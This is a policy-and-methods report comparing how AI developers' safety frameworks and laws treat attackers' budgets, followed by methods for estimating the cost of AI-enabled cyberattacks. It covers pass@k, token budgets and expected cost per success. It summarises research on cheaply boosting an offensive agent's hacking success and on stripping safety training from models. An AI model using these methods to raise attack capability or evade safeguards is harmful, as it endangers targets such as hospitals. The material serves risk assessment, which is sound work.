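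The threshold still affects which attackers the safeguards should withstand. For models at the lower level, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation extends to well-resourced attackers only at the higher level, where they should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably. The actors Mythos 5 could significantly help were the ones that the recommendation for its level doesn't clearly cover.

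Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, which accompanied it. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, frames the question as whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. If Anthropic's testers frame it the same way, they are still considering time saved, even though the threshold no longer mentions it. The reviewers also noted that, as far as they knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May. If so, Anthropic has added no automated CB-2 test since its judgement became difficult.

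### Meta's "net new" test

Meta includes cost in its definition of the harms it will consider. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently achieve it as described with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. The description can include the scale of the harm, the actor and the cost.

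Including cost makes sense because a test only of whether an attack was possible would miss a model that cut the cost of the hospital attack from $1 million to $20,000.

Whether a saving counts as net new depends on how much detail the assessor puts into the description of the outcome. If the description includes the price, almost any saving counts. Suppose the model cuts the price of shutting down a hospital network from $1 million to $990,000. Nobody could previously carry out the attack for $990,000, so the outcome at that price is net new, and the model has uniquely enabled the attack for a group with exactly that budget. If the description leaves out the price, the outcome was already achievable and no saving counts, not even a cut to $20,000.

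This objection was most damaging to Meta's first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* (2025). It assigned a model the highest risk level, which called for stopping development, if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Depending on the reading, "uniquely enable" could cover a saving of 1% or exclude any attack that a rich enough actor could already carry out.

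Version 2 of Meta's framework gives a partial answer. The "net new" test now helps select which outcomes the framework covers, and a separate test determines how risky a given model is. Meta rates a model as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whether or not the attack was already possible. For the main cyber scenarios, the attack must also take significantly less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI, so a fiftyfold saving would qualify but a 1% saving would not.

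Meta doesn't say how large a saving must be to count as significant, so a model that halves the price of an attack could fall on either side of the line. One of the two ways a model can reach the critical level also still uses the phrase "uniquely enable", with no rule about cost. Version 2 therefore deals with trivial savings in cyberattacks but leaves intermediate ones to judgement. I doubt any wording would do much better without a number or an estimate of how many more actors could afford the attack.

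The framework contains one definite measure of time, in a cyber scenario about the automated discovery and use of software flaws that would take expert human teams a month or more to find, on average. The other cyber scenarios cover break-ins at organisations with ordinary security for their type, and large-scale scams.

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta sorts actors by skill and resources:

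| Actor | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Small cells with low or moderate skill | Known weapons of medium impact |
| Well-resourced groups with high skill | Weapons as harmful as known high-impact agents |
| Groups with extensive resources | Faster development of biological weapons with new capabilities |

None of these tiers has a budget in dollars. In the last row, Meta counts a meaningful acceleration as enough, even for a group that can already pay for almost anything. The imaginary model that cuts an expert project from three years to one would probably count under Meta's wording but might not under Anthropic's. A large budget doesn't exclude an actor from either framework's highest tier, but Anthropic gives an example of the budget it means, while Meta leaves "extensive" undefined.

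Meta assesses models before it adds safeguards, and aims for "maximum elicitation" with the software and tools available in the planned form of release. It also promises to report the time and resources its testers used. This may be useful because a reader could compare the testers' effort with the budget of the actor in each scenario.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has a "net new" criterion nearly identical to Meta's, including the reference to scale, actor and cost. OpenAI uses it to help choose which kinds of harm to track. The hospital example therefore raises the same problem at that stage, but not for the framework's thresholds, because they describe abilities.

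A model reaches OpenAI's high threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It reaches the critical threshold if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process with suitable equipment and no human help. Neither threshold includes a budget or a deadline. If an expert needed the model, $5 million and three years to develop such a threat, the model would seem to meet the critical threshold, although testers would have trouble showing it.

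For cyberattacks, OpenAI's high threshold covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to operations at scale, by automating either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important flaws. A model can meet this threshold by making attacks cheaper, though the threshold doesn't specify a price. Skilled labour is expensive, so a group that could afford to attack only two hospitals might be able to attack a hundred if a model replaced that labour. The critical threshold covers attacks on hardened targets without human intervention, so the emphasis is on what the model can do by itself.

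OpenAI, like Anthropic, is more precise about AI research than about weapons. Its critical threshold for self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This precision is probably partly because developers can measure their own pace of research, but not that of a terrorist group or a secret state programme.

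Google DeepMind once had a numerical rule for the cost of cyberattacks. The second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, set one threshold at help that reduced the overall cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. For the million-dollar hospital attack, that would have meant cutting the cost to $100,000 or less. This rule answers the objection to "net new" because it excludes a 1% saving but includes a fiftyfold one.

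A fixed factor is also flawed, because the number of actors who can newly afford the attack matters more than the ratio of the prices. In the actor-budget model, a tenfold price cut from $100 million to $10 million might add only a handful of actors, while a fourfold cut from $40,000 to $10,000 might add thousands.

In the third version of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the factor of ten with uplift sufficient to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This is closer in principle to the actor-budget model, because whether a saving counts could depend on how many attackers it brings in rather than on its size. The change is an improvement, but outsiders can no longer apply the test without knowing the company's estimates and what it means by "severe".

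The same version describes the actors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as having low to medium resources. A route that only a well-funded organisation could afford therefore appears to fall outside this threshold, however much harm it could cause. Google DeepMind's wording thus excludes the kind of team that Anthropic's higher threshold describes. Whether this leaves a serious gap depends on how much AI would add to what such organisations can already do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could add a significant amount.

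### When competitors' models count

Anthropic now uses a strict baseline for its thresholds but still considers competitors when it decides whether to release a model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make its own acceptable. The 2026 versions include separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

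Anthropic attaches conditions to this argument. If AI risk across the industry is high and the company's case rests partly on the risks that other systems unavoidably pose, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what benefits justify continuing. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

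OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, and considers evaluations and incidents involving other models when it estimates residual risk. But for its main cyber scenarios, it compares only with what is feasible without frontier AI.

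These clauses matter for costly routes because a competitor's model may be costly to misuse. Suppose two models have the same dangerous ability, but an attacker would need $1 million to get past the safeguards on a competitor's model and only $20,000 to get past those on a new one. A company that compared only the models' abilities would find no added risk. None of the clauses explicitly mentions the attacker's cost, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's both refer to safeguards, which would allow a company to consider that cost.

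### Who is responsible for a modified model

Legislators have used cost limits mostly to divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and anyone who later changes it. The clearest example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who further trained a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Below those limits, the modified copy would have been a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm.

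Under the bill, a $10 million threshold would have helped determine who was responsible for a modified open-weight model, although the danger does not change at that amount. If an attacker spent $1 million retraining a model to help with a weapon, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to guard against this. If the attacker spent $15 million and used enough computing power, the attacker would have been responsible for the modified model.

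The bill used a different definition to decide which harms mattered. "Critical harm" included mass casualties from certain weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. This exclusion would not have supported an assessor who dismissed a model's help because a state could get the same help from a million-dollar team of specialists, since ordinary people can't hire such a team.

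California enacted a narrower law in 2025, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later modifications, but drops the $100 million training-cost threshold. The law doesn't set a budget for the attacker, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Much as under Anthropic's 2023 baseline, a developer can't discount a danger just because another company's model gives the same information.

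The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models draw the line at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. They treat a company that uses more than that to modify a model as the provider of a new one. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is 10²⁵ operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk if their training used more than 10²⁵.

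Anthropic thought in 2023 that an attacker could remove a model's safety training for under 1% of what the model cost to train. Someone who did that to an open-weight model would use far less than the Commission's limit of a third of the original computing power, so they would not become the provider of a new model, however dangerous the result.

Anthropic's 1% rule was meant to identify dangerous models, while the Commission's one-third rule identifies modifications big enough to justify giving someone else the legal duties of a provider. The Commission's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it tolerates more risk than Anthropic did, and it isn't evidence that modifications below a third pose little risk.

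### How hard to test

The EU provision that comes closest to addressing an attacker's budget is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, covers models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree that, where deliberate misuse is relevant, their testers will be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as misuse actors realistically could be. For this, testers may need to give the model more computing power while it works, supply it with tools or train it further.

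The code's approach resembles the one Anthropic adopted in 2024 and has the same strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't set a figure in dollars or hours for each type of actor, so two companies could follow it in good faith and put in very different amounts of effort.

For both weapons and cyberattacks, the risks that the code requires every signatory to assess also include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. A costly route can be relevant under either description. Making an attack affordable to more people lowers a barrier, and helping a rich actor do more damage increases the impact even if no new actor can afford to try.

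NIST's 2025 draft guidelines recommend similar care, including a margin of safety, but have no legal force. They let each developer decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable, and they don't set a budget above which a route can be ignored. That is sensible for guidance covering many kinds of harm, but a developer who wants to dismiss expensive routes has to justify that decision itself.

### The limits compared

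| Rule | Actors, cost or time | Baseline | What the limit decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Further work costing under 1% of training cost; mainly non-state attackers | Search engines and textbooks, excluding other advanced AI | Danger: whether a model needs stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, new weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs; no time limit | The best AI models of 2023 | Danger: whether safeguards should withstand well-resourced attackers |
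| Meta, version 2 | "Significantly" less money or time for the main cyberattacks; tiers of skill and resources for weapons | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Danger: which harms count and whether a model needs safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices for known weapons, experts for new ones; no budget or deadline | Tools available in 2021 | Danger: whether a model needs stronger safeguards |
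| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources for weapons; no fixed saving for cyberattacks | Expected harm without the model's uplift | Danger: whether a model needs stronger safeguards |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations for modifications | Information reasonably available to an ordinary person, for harm only | Responsibility: whether the original developer or the modifier has the duties |
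| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including modifications; no attacker budget | Public sources other than foundation models, for harm only | Responsibility: which developers the law covers |
| European Commission guidelines | More than a third of the original computing power | None | Responsibility: whether a modifier becomes a provider |
| EU Code of Practice | The realistic abilities of misuse actors | None fixed in the rule on testing effort | Testing: how hard evaluators must try |
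| NIST draft, 2025 | A margin for attackers' extra time, resources and knowledge | What actors could do with existing tools | Advice: how to interpret tests and set one's own limit |

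## How is the cost of reaching a capability estimated?

A criterion in Meta's framework is whether a model lets someone mount an attack for significantly less money or time. Judging this requires an estimate of what the attack would cost. Evaluators make that estimate with a *cost-to-capability curve*, which plots the level of capability an actor can reach against what the actor spends. A single test score is one point on the curve, often near the low-spending end.

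The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, because a computer can run thousands of practice attacks and automatically check whether each one worked. Laboratory work on a virus can't be tested this way, so the methods below only partly apply to it.

### Building the curve

Suppose an assessor wants to know what it would cost the ransom group to have an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) take over a hospital's network. The procedure has six steps.

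1. Fix the task and the standard of success. The task might be to take control of a replica of the network. Doing so once in any number of tries is a much cheaper standard to meet than doing so nine times in ten.
2. Fix what the actor may change, from simply repeating the attempt to rewriting the agent's instructions, adding tools or retraining the model.
3. Spend increasing budgets, from what a casual attacker would pay up to what the richest relevant actor could.
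4. Record how often the agent succeeds at each budget, and keep the cost of the failures.
5. Convert attempts and computing power into money and time, and add anything else the actor has to pay for.
6. State the uncertainty, including the number of runs and whether success was still rising at the largest budget.

Evaluators can use one set of runs to estimate scores at many budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let each run continue up to a large limit and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. If two runs in ten succeed within a million tokens and three more within ten million, the score is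 20% at a million tokens and 50% at ten million.

Cutting long runs short may not show what an agent would do if it knew its budget was small. In a review of ways to measure agents' abilities, METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a day plans differently from someone who expects to work for a week.

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

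growth at the limit = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth in the success rate is expressed in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million, growth is 3 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. They treat growth below 1 point as a plateau.

Converting tokens into dollars is easy for a hosted model because the provider charges by the token, but the result goes out of date when prices change. A count of computing operations stays valid longer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens, whichever chip it runs on.

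How long the work takes depends on how the actor organises it. A hundred two-hour attempts take more than eight days if run one after another, or two hours if run at the same time on a hundred copies of the agent, for about the same price. One long attempt in which each step depends on the last is much harder to speed up by spending more money.

### The cost of repeated attempts

Suppose the agent takes over the replica network in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

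pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. To find how many attempts an actor needs, solve for *k*, which gives ln(1 − target) ÷ ln(1 − p), and round up.

| Chance of at least one success | Attempts | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | $1,750 |
| 64% | 50 | $2,500 |
| 90% | 114 | $5,700 |
| 99% | 228 | $11,400 |

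An actor would need to have these budgets available, but one who stops at the first success will spend $2,500 on average, which is the $50 price of an attempt divided by the 2% chance that it works. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, proposes using this average, the *expected cost per success*, alongside the success rate. On one of the company's challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, so the expected cost per success was $224. Nearly any criminal group could afford that, even though the success rate makes the model look weak.

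In another of its challenges, the estimated cost depends heavily on when the tester ends a run. The model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The successful runs averaged only $7.15, because the agent stopped when it reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the limit. Ending every run at $10 would bring the cost per success below $500, even if it lost half the successes. AISI and Irregular have also found that, on difficult challenges, the cost per success first falls as the limit rises, because more runs succeed, and then rises as the extra spending goes to runs that would never succeed.

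An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 12 runs, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 126 ÷ 792, or 84%. Simply putting the observed rate of 25% into the earlier formula gives 76%, which is too low on average.

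Cost estimates from small samples are very uncertain. If the rate of 4.16% came from one success in 24 runs, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

A score of zero can be just as uninformative. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 78% chance of failing twelve times in a row. Twelve failures are also consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. At $50 an attempt, a tester who has spent $600 without a success therefore can't rule out an average cost per success as low as about $230. For this reason, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping when they report a task as unsolved.

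### When attempts are not independent

The formula works well when an agent retries the same task from the same starting point. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues tested it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), using data from language models that attempted each of 128 mathematics problems many times. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

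A cost estimate can be wrong when an assessor treats the average success rate across many tasks as the chance of success on each one. For example, an agent might attack a hundred hospital networks and succeed in 2% of attempts overall. If every network has a 2% chance of falling to each attempt, 114 attempts on each will break into about ninety of them. If two networks fall every time and the other 98 never do, the extra attempts will not break into any more.

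Real sets of tasks usually lie somewhere between, and average success often follows a power law:

average success ≈ exp(a·k^(−b))

Here *a* is negative and *b* is positive. With one attempt the formula gives exp(a), so *a* fixes the starting point, while *b* controls how quickly further attempts help. A starting rate of 2% means that *a* is about −3.9. If *b* is 0.3 (an invented value), the budgets look very different:

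| Average success | If every task has a 2% chance | If success follows the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 attempts per task, $1,750 | About 320 attempts, $16,000 |
| 90% | 114 attempts per task, $5,700 | About 170,000 attempts, $8.5 million |

The returns diminish because the agent solves the easy tasks early and further attempts go to harder ones. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears only if the density of tasks with single-attempt success rate *p* is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, *b* is 1 and the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1 ÷ (k + 1), so nine attempts give a 90% average success rate. When *b* is below 1, tasks are concentrated at success rates close to zero, and the last few percentage points of success take an extremely large number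 of attempts.

Which curve matters therefore depends on whether the actor can choose the target. A group willing to extort any hospital can try each one a few times and move on, so it needs only the effort that the easiest networks require. If a group wants one particular hospital, it doesn't know in advance how hard that network is to break into, so the averaged curve is a better guide to its chances.

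Independence also fails when attempts affect one another. Failed logins can lock an account or alert staff, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. An actor who studies each failure can improve the odds of success.

### Spending before and during an attack

An actor can pay for computing power at two stages. *Adaptation-time compute* goes into improving a model or agent before anyone uses it, for example by retraining it. *Deployment-time compute* goes into running the agent on the task. Adaptation is a fixed cost that the actor can spread over many targets. A group that spends $10,000 improving an agent and $100 running it against each hospital pays $10,100 to attack one hospital, but $110 per hospital to attack a thousand.

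Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured what both kinds of spending could achieve on a small budget. They used existing software to run Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, as an agent. They tested it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must get past a program's defences to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises came from three collections, InterCode CTF (100 tasks from a competition for high-school students), NYU CTF (200 tasks from a university's annual competition) and Cybench (40 tasks from four other competitions). More attempts and longer attempts raised success on all three, with diminishing returns.

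For the main comparison, the team removed ten broken tasks from InterCode CTF and divided the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing. The imagined adversary had no help from a stronger model or from outside knowledge, and had eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, or the equivalent. At 2025 rental prices, that cost less than $36. The team considered five kinds of change:

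| Change | When the actor pays | What the budget allowed |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts at each task | Deployment | Up to 33 attempts |
| More steps within an attempt | Deployment | Single-attempt success stopped improving at 40 steps, after 2.5 chip-hours |
| New instructions after each failure | Deployment | Up to 15 revisions |
| Retraining the model on its own successes | Adaptation | One round, at 7.1 chip-hours including tests |
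| Redesigning how the agent plans and uses tools | Adaptation | About three redesigns |

The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. Revising the instructions after each failure, the best option within the budget, raised this to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Simple repetition also produced a large gain. Part of the improvement comes from comparing one attempt with many and counting a task as solved if any attempt worked. This is fair only if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

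Wei and colleagues count the best of *k* attempts only in settings that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. For live systems, which might lock accounts or block suspicious visitors, they assume a single attempt, so the attacker can't try again or revise the instructions after a failure. The attacker can still give the agent more steps or pay to adapt it beforehand.

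How much retraining is best depends on how many attempts an actor gets. The team retrained the model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and after five passes it did better on tasks it hadn't seen. After ten passes, it did better still on single attempts at the development tasks, but its answers had become less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. An actor might accept that loss of variety with only one chance at a live target, but would not if they could retry.

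The $36 covers only chip rental, not the work of setting up the agent, gathering practice tasks and writing the software to retrain the model. The retraining also ran on 16 chips at once, which an attacker would have to find somewhere to rent. On the other hand, the team used simple methods and allowed no outside help, so a capable attacker could probably get more from the same computing power.

In Wei, in *The "Bubble" of Risk*, the lead author argues that performance-cost curves also bear on legal negligence, which depends partly on whether a harm was foreseeable. A modification that costs $36 is easier to foresee than one that costs $10 million. (The vetoed California bill drew its line for modified models at the larger figure.)

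The absolute scores are now out of date. The model was well behind the leading ones even in 2025, and results on high-school exercises are weak evidence of what an agent could do to a company. The method is still useful, as is the finding that a test with one attempt and a fixed setup can miss large gains that cost almost nothing.

### Results at larger token budgets

More recent tests have used much stronger models and much larger budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described joint work with Irregular in which each organisation ran its private cyber tests with unusually high limits: 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10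 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, 15 more points require five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. Even at the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost only about $10 and none cost as much as $60, so an individual attacker could afford many runs. Evaluators spend more because they have to repeat the runs across dozens of tasks and several models.

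McFadyen and colleagues analysed how ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 performed on 71 AISI capture-the-flag tasks. By their measure, all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so scores at that budget understate what the models would achieve with a larger one. Newer models solved harder tasks, and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on the cyber tasks they could solve, though this was less consistent across the study's other benchmarks.

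Longer operations need larger token budgets. An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version levelled off within that limit, after completing most of the steps on average.

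The token budget also changes how quickly AI seems to be progressing. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An assessor who tracks only tests at the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both the models' current ability and how fast it is growing.

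The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In a separate analysis, AISI said that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon, and that its tasks were too short to show how quickly reliability falls on longer ones. An estimate of 14 hours from a similar set of tasks must depend heavily on the few long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

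AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a person would need, as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. By that estimate, a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples (thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's) suggest a steeper rise, so the relationship is more useful for choosing a test budget than for estimating the cost of an attack.

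Larger token budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added about a third of a point on a set of medical conversations. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing a break-in. McFadyen and colleagues found some support for this on a broad test of expert knowledge. Letting the model submit repeated answers added 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they didn't.

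Developers have begun to publish costs too. Irregular notes that Anthropic reported the average cost per attempt on one cyber benchmark in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that OpenAI reported the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges in an update to its card for GPT-5.2. When Irregular wrote, most system cards still reported only success rates.

### Summary measures

Whole curves are awkward to compare, so several papers reduce each one to one or two numbers. Ehghaghi and colleagues study the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. They define a *risk-compute curve*, which plots the share of attempts that succeed within a budget against the average computing power used, and take two main measures from it.

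*Compute to τ% risk* is the smallest average amount of computing power at which the success rate reaches a chosen level τ. They use 50%, and set the value to infinity if the curve never gets there within the tested budget. *Average efficiency* is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computing power spent. (By this definition it is simply the average success rate across the budgets, although the paper describes it as risk per unit of compute.)

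These numbers can hide how success depends on the budget. In a hypothetical example, Model A succeeds 35% of the time at every budget, while Model B always fails below 65 units of computing power and always succeeds from 65 up to the test's limit of 100.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 20 units | 35% | 0% |
| Success with 100 units | 35% | 100% |
| Compute to 50% risk | Infinite | 65 units |
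| Area under the curve | 35 | 35 |
| Average efficiency | 35% | 35% |

The area under the curve is the same for both models. Only B looks dangerous when measured by compute to 50% risk, even though A is the one that helps an actor with 20 units. For a costly route, the simplest measure, the success rate at the relevant actor's budget, is often the most useful. An assessor considering several actors needs the success rate at each actor's budget.

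METR also describes measures that compare an agent with human workers. *Human-relative cost* is what people would charge to reach a given score, divided by what the agent costs. If specialists would charge a million dollars for the hospital attack and an agent could do it for $20,000, the ratio is 50. This measure fits marginal risk well because it includes the baseline. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people given the same money. In many tasks, agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, so an actor with a budget above the horizon who had to choose between them would do better to hire people.

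METR also describes a measure by Erol and colleagues, the *frontier cost-of-pass*, which uses the cost of the cheapest available way to complete each task, whether that is a model or a human expert. This is closer to how a sensible attacker would choose a method. A comparison limited to the newest model could miss a weaker one whose successes are cheaper.

### Sources of error

Weak elicitation makes a route look more expensive than it is. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work across many tasks, and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. A determined attacker might build better tools for one target. Irregular recommends adding a margin to cost estimates for this reason, but nobody has established how large the margin should be.

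Short tests cause a similar error. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Long tasks are also the most expensive to build and run, so evaluators have few of them. McFadyen and colleagues' results for extended network attacks come from a single simulated network, with five runs per model. Assessors therefore have very little evidence about month-long operations.

Evaluators can extend a curve beyond the budget they tested, but the result depends on the formula they choose. A success rate that rises by 3 percentage points with each doubling would eventually pass 100%, so the pattern must stop at some point. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a better method for repeated attempts. They estimate how single-attempt success rates vary across tasks, including how many tasks the model has never solved, then calculate how more attempts would change the overall success rate. On artificial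 data with a known answer, this cut the error in the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the averages. They still have to assume that the unsolved tasks follow the same pattern as the solved ones. After a hundred failures, no statistical method can distinguish a task with a one-in-a-million chance of success from an impossible one.

Attacks that succeed on a benchmark may also fail against real targets, so benchmark results can make attacks look cheaper than they are. AISI cautions that its simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because they lack some security features. Failures also have worse consequences for the attacker on a live target than in a test, so Irregular limits its measure to attackers who can try many targets and keep going after failures. For a state agency attacking one well-defended system, the chance of success in the first few attempts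 matters more than the average cost.

Most published estimates leave out labour. Suppose the $224 success on Irregular's challenge first required someone to spend 80 hours setting up the agent, at $100 an hour. The first success would then cost $8,224, and running the model would account for less than 3% of that. If the same setup served for a hundred successes, each would cost $304. The $224 figure is therefore less misleading if the actor plans to use the agent many times, or if somebody else has already posted the software for free.

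An estimate that counts only computing power can leave out nearly all the cost of laboratory work. METR recommends counting everything an attempt requires, including the cost of running experiments. If each attempt needs $50 of computing power and a $20,000 laboratory test, and 2% of attempts succeed, a success takes fifty attempts on average, costing $2,500 in computing power and $1 million in laboratory work. Making the model free would save about 0.25% of the total. Raising the success rate from 2% to 20% would cut the total to about $100,000, so for such a route an assessor should pay much more attention to how AI changes each attempt's chance of success than to the price of running the model.

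## How quickly do costly routes become cheap?

An estimate of a route's cost goes out of date. Suppose an assessor finds that an attack would cost $10 million and concludes that no likely attacker could afford it. Developers then release cheaper models, chip makers sell faster chips, and somebody publishes the weights of a model as good as the one the assessor tested. The conclusion becomes false when the price falls within the budget of a group the assessor had ruled out.

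To estimate when that will happen, the assessor needs to know how fast the cost is falling. Published rates run from less than twofold a year to 900-fold, partly because researchers measure different things. People often confuse four trends:

| Trend | What it measures | Attacker it matters to most |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token at fixed performance | What a provider charges for a given amount of text from a model of a given ability | One who rents a hosted model |
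| Price per completed task | The whole bill for getting a job done, however many tokens it takes | One who runs an agent |
| Compute needed to train to a fixed level | The computing power it takes to build a model of a given ability | One who would train a model from scratch |
| Open-weight lag | The months before a downloadable model matches a closed one | One who wants no provider watching |

The first two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models that each scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

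### Price per token

Epoch AI analyzed token prices to measure how quickly the price of reaching various scores on six benchmarks had fallen over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would persist.

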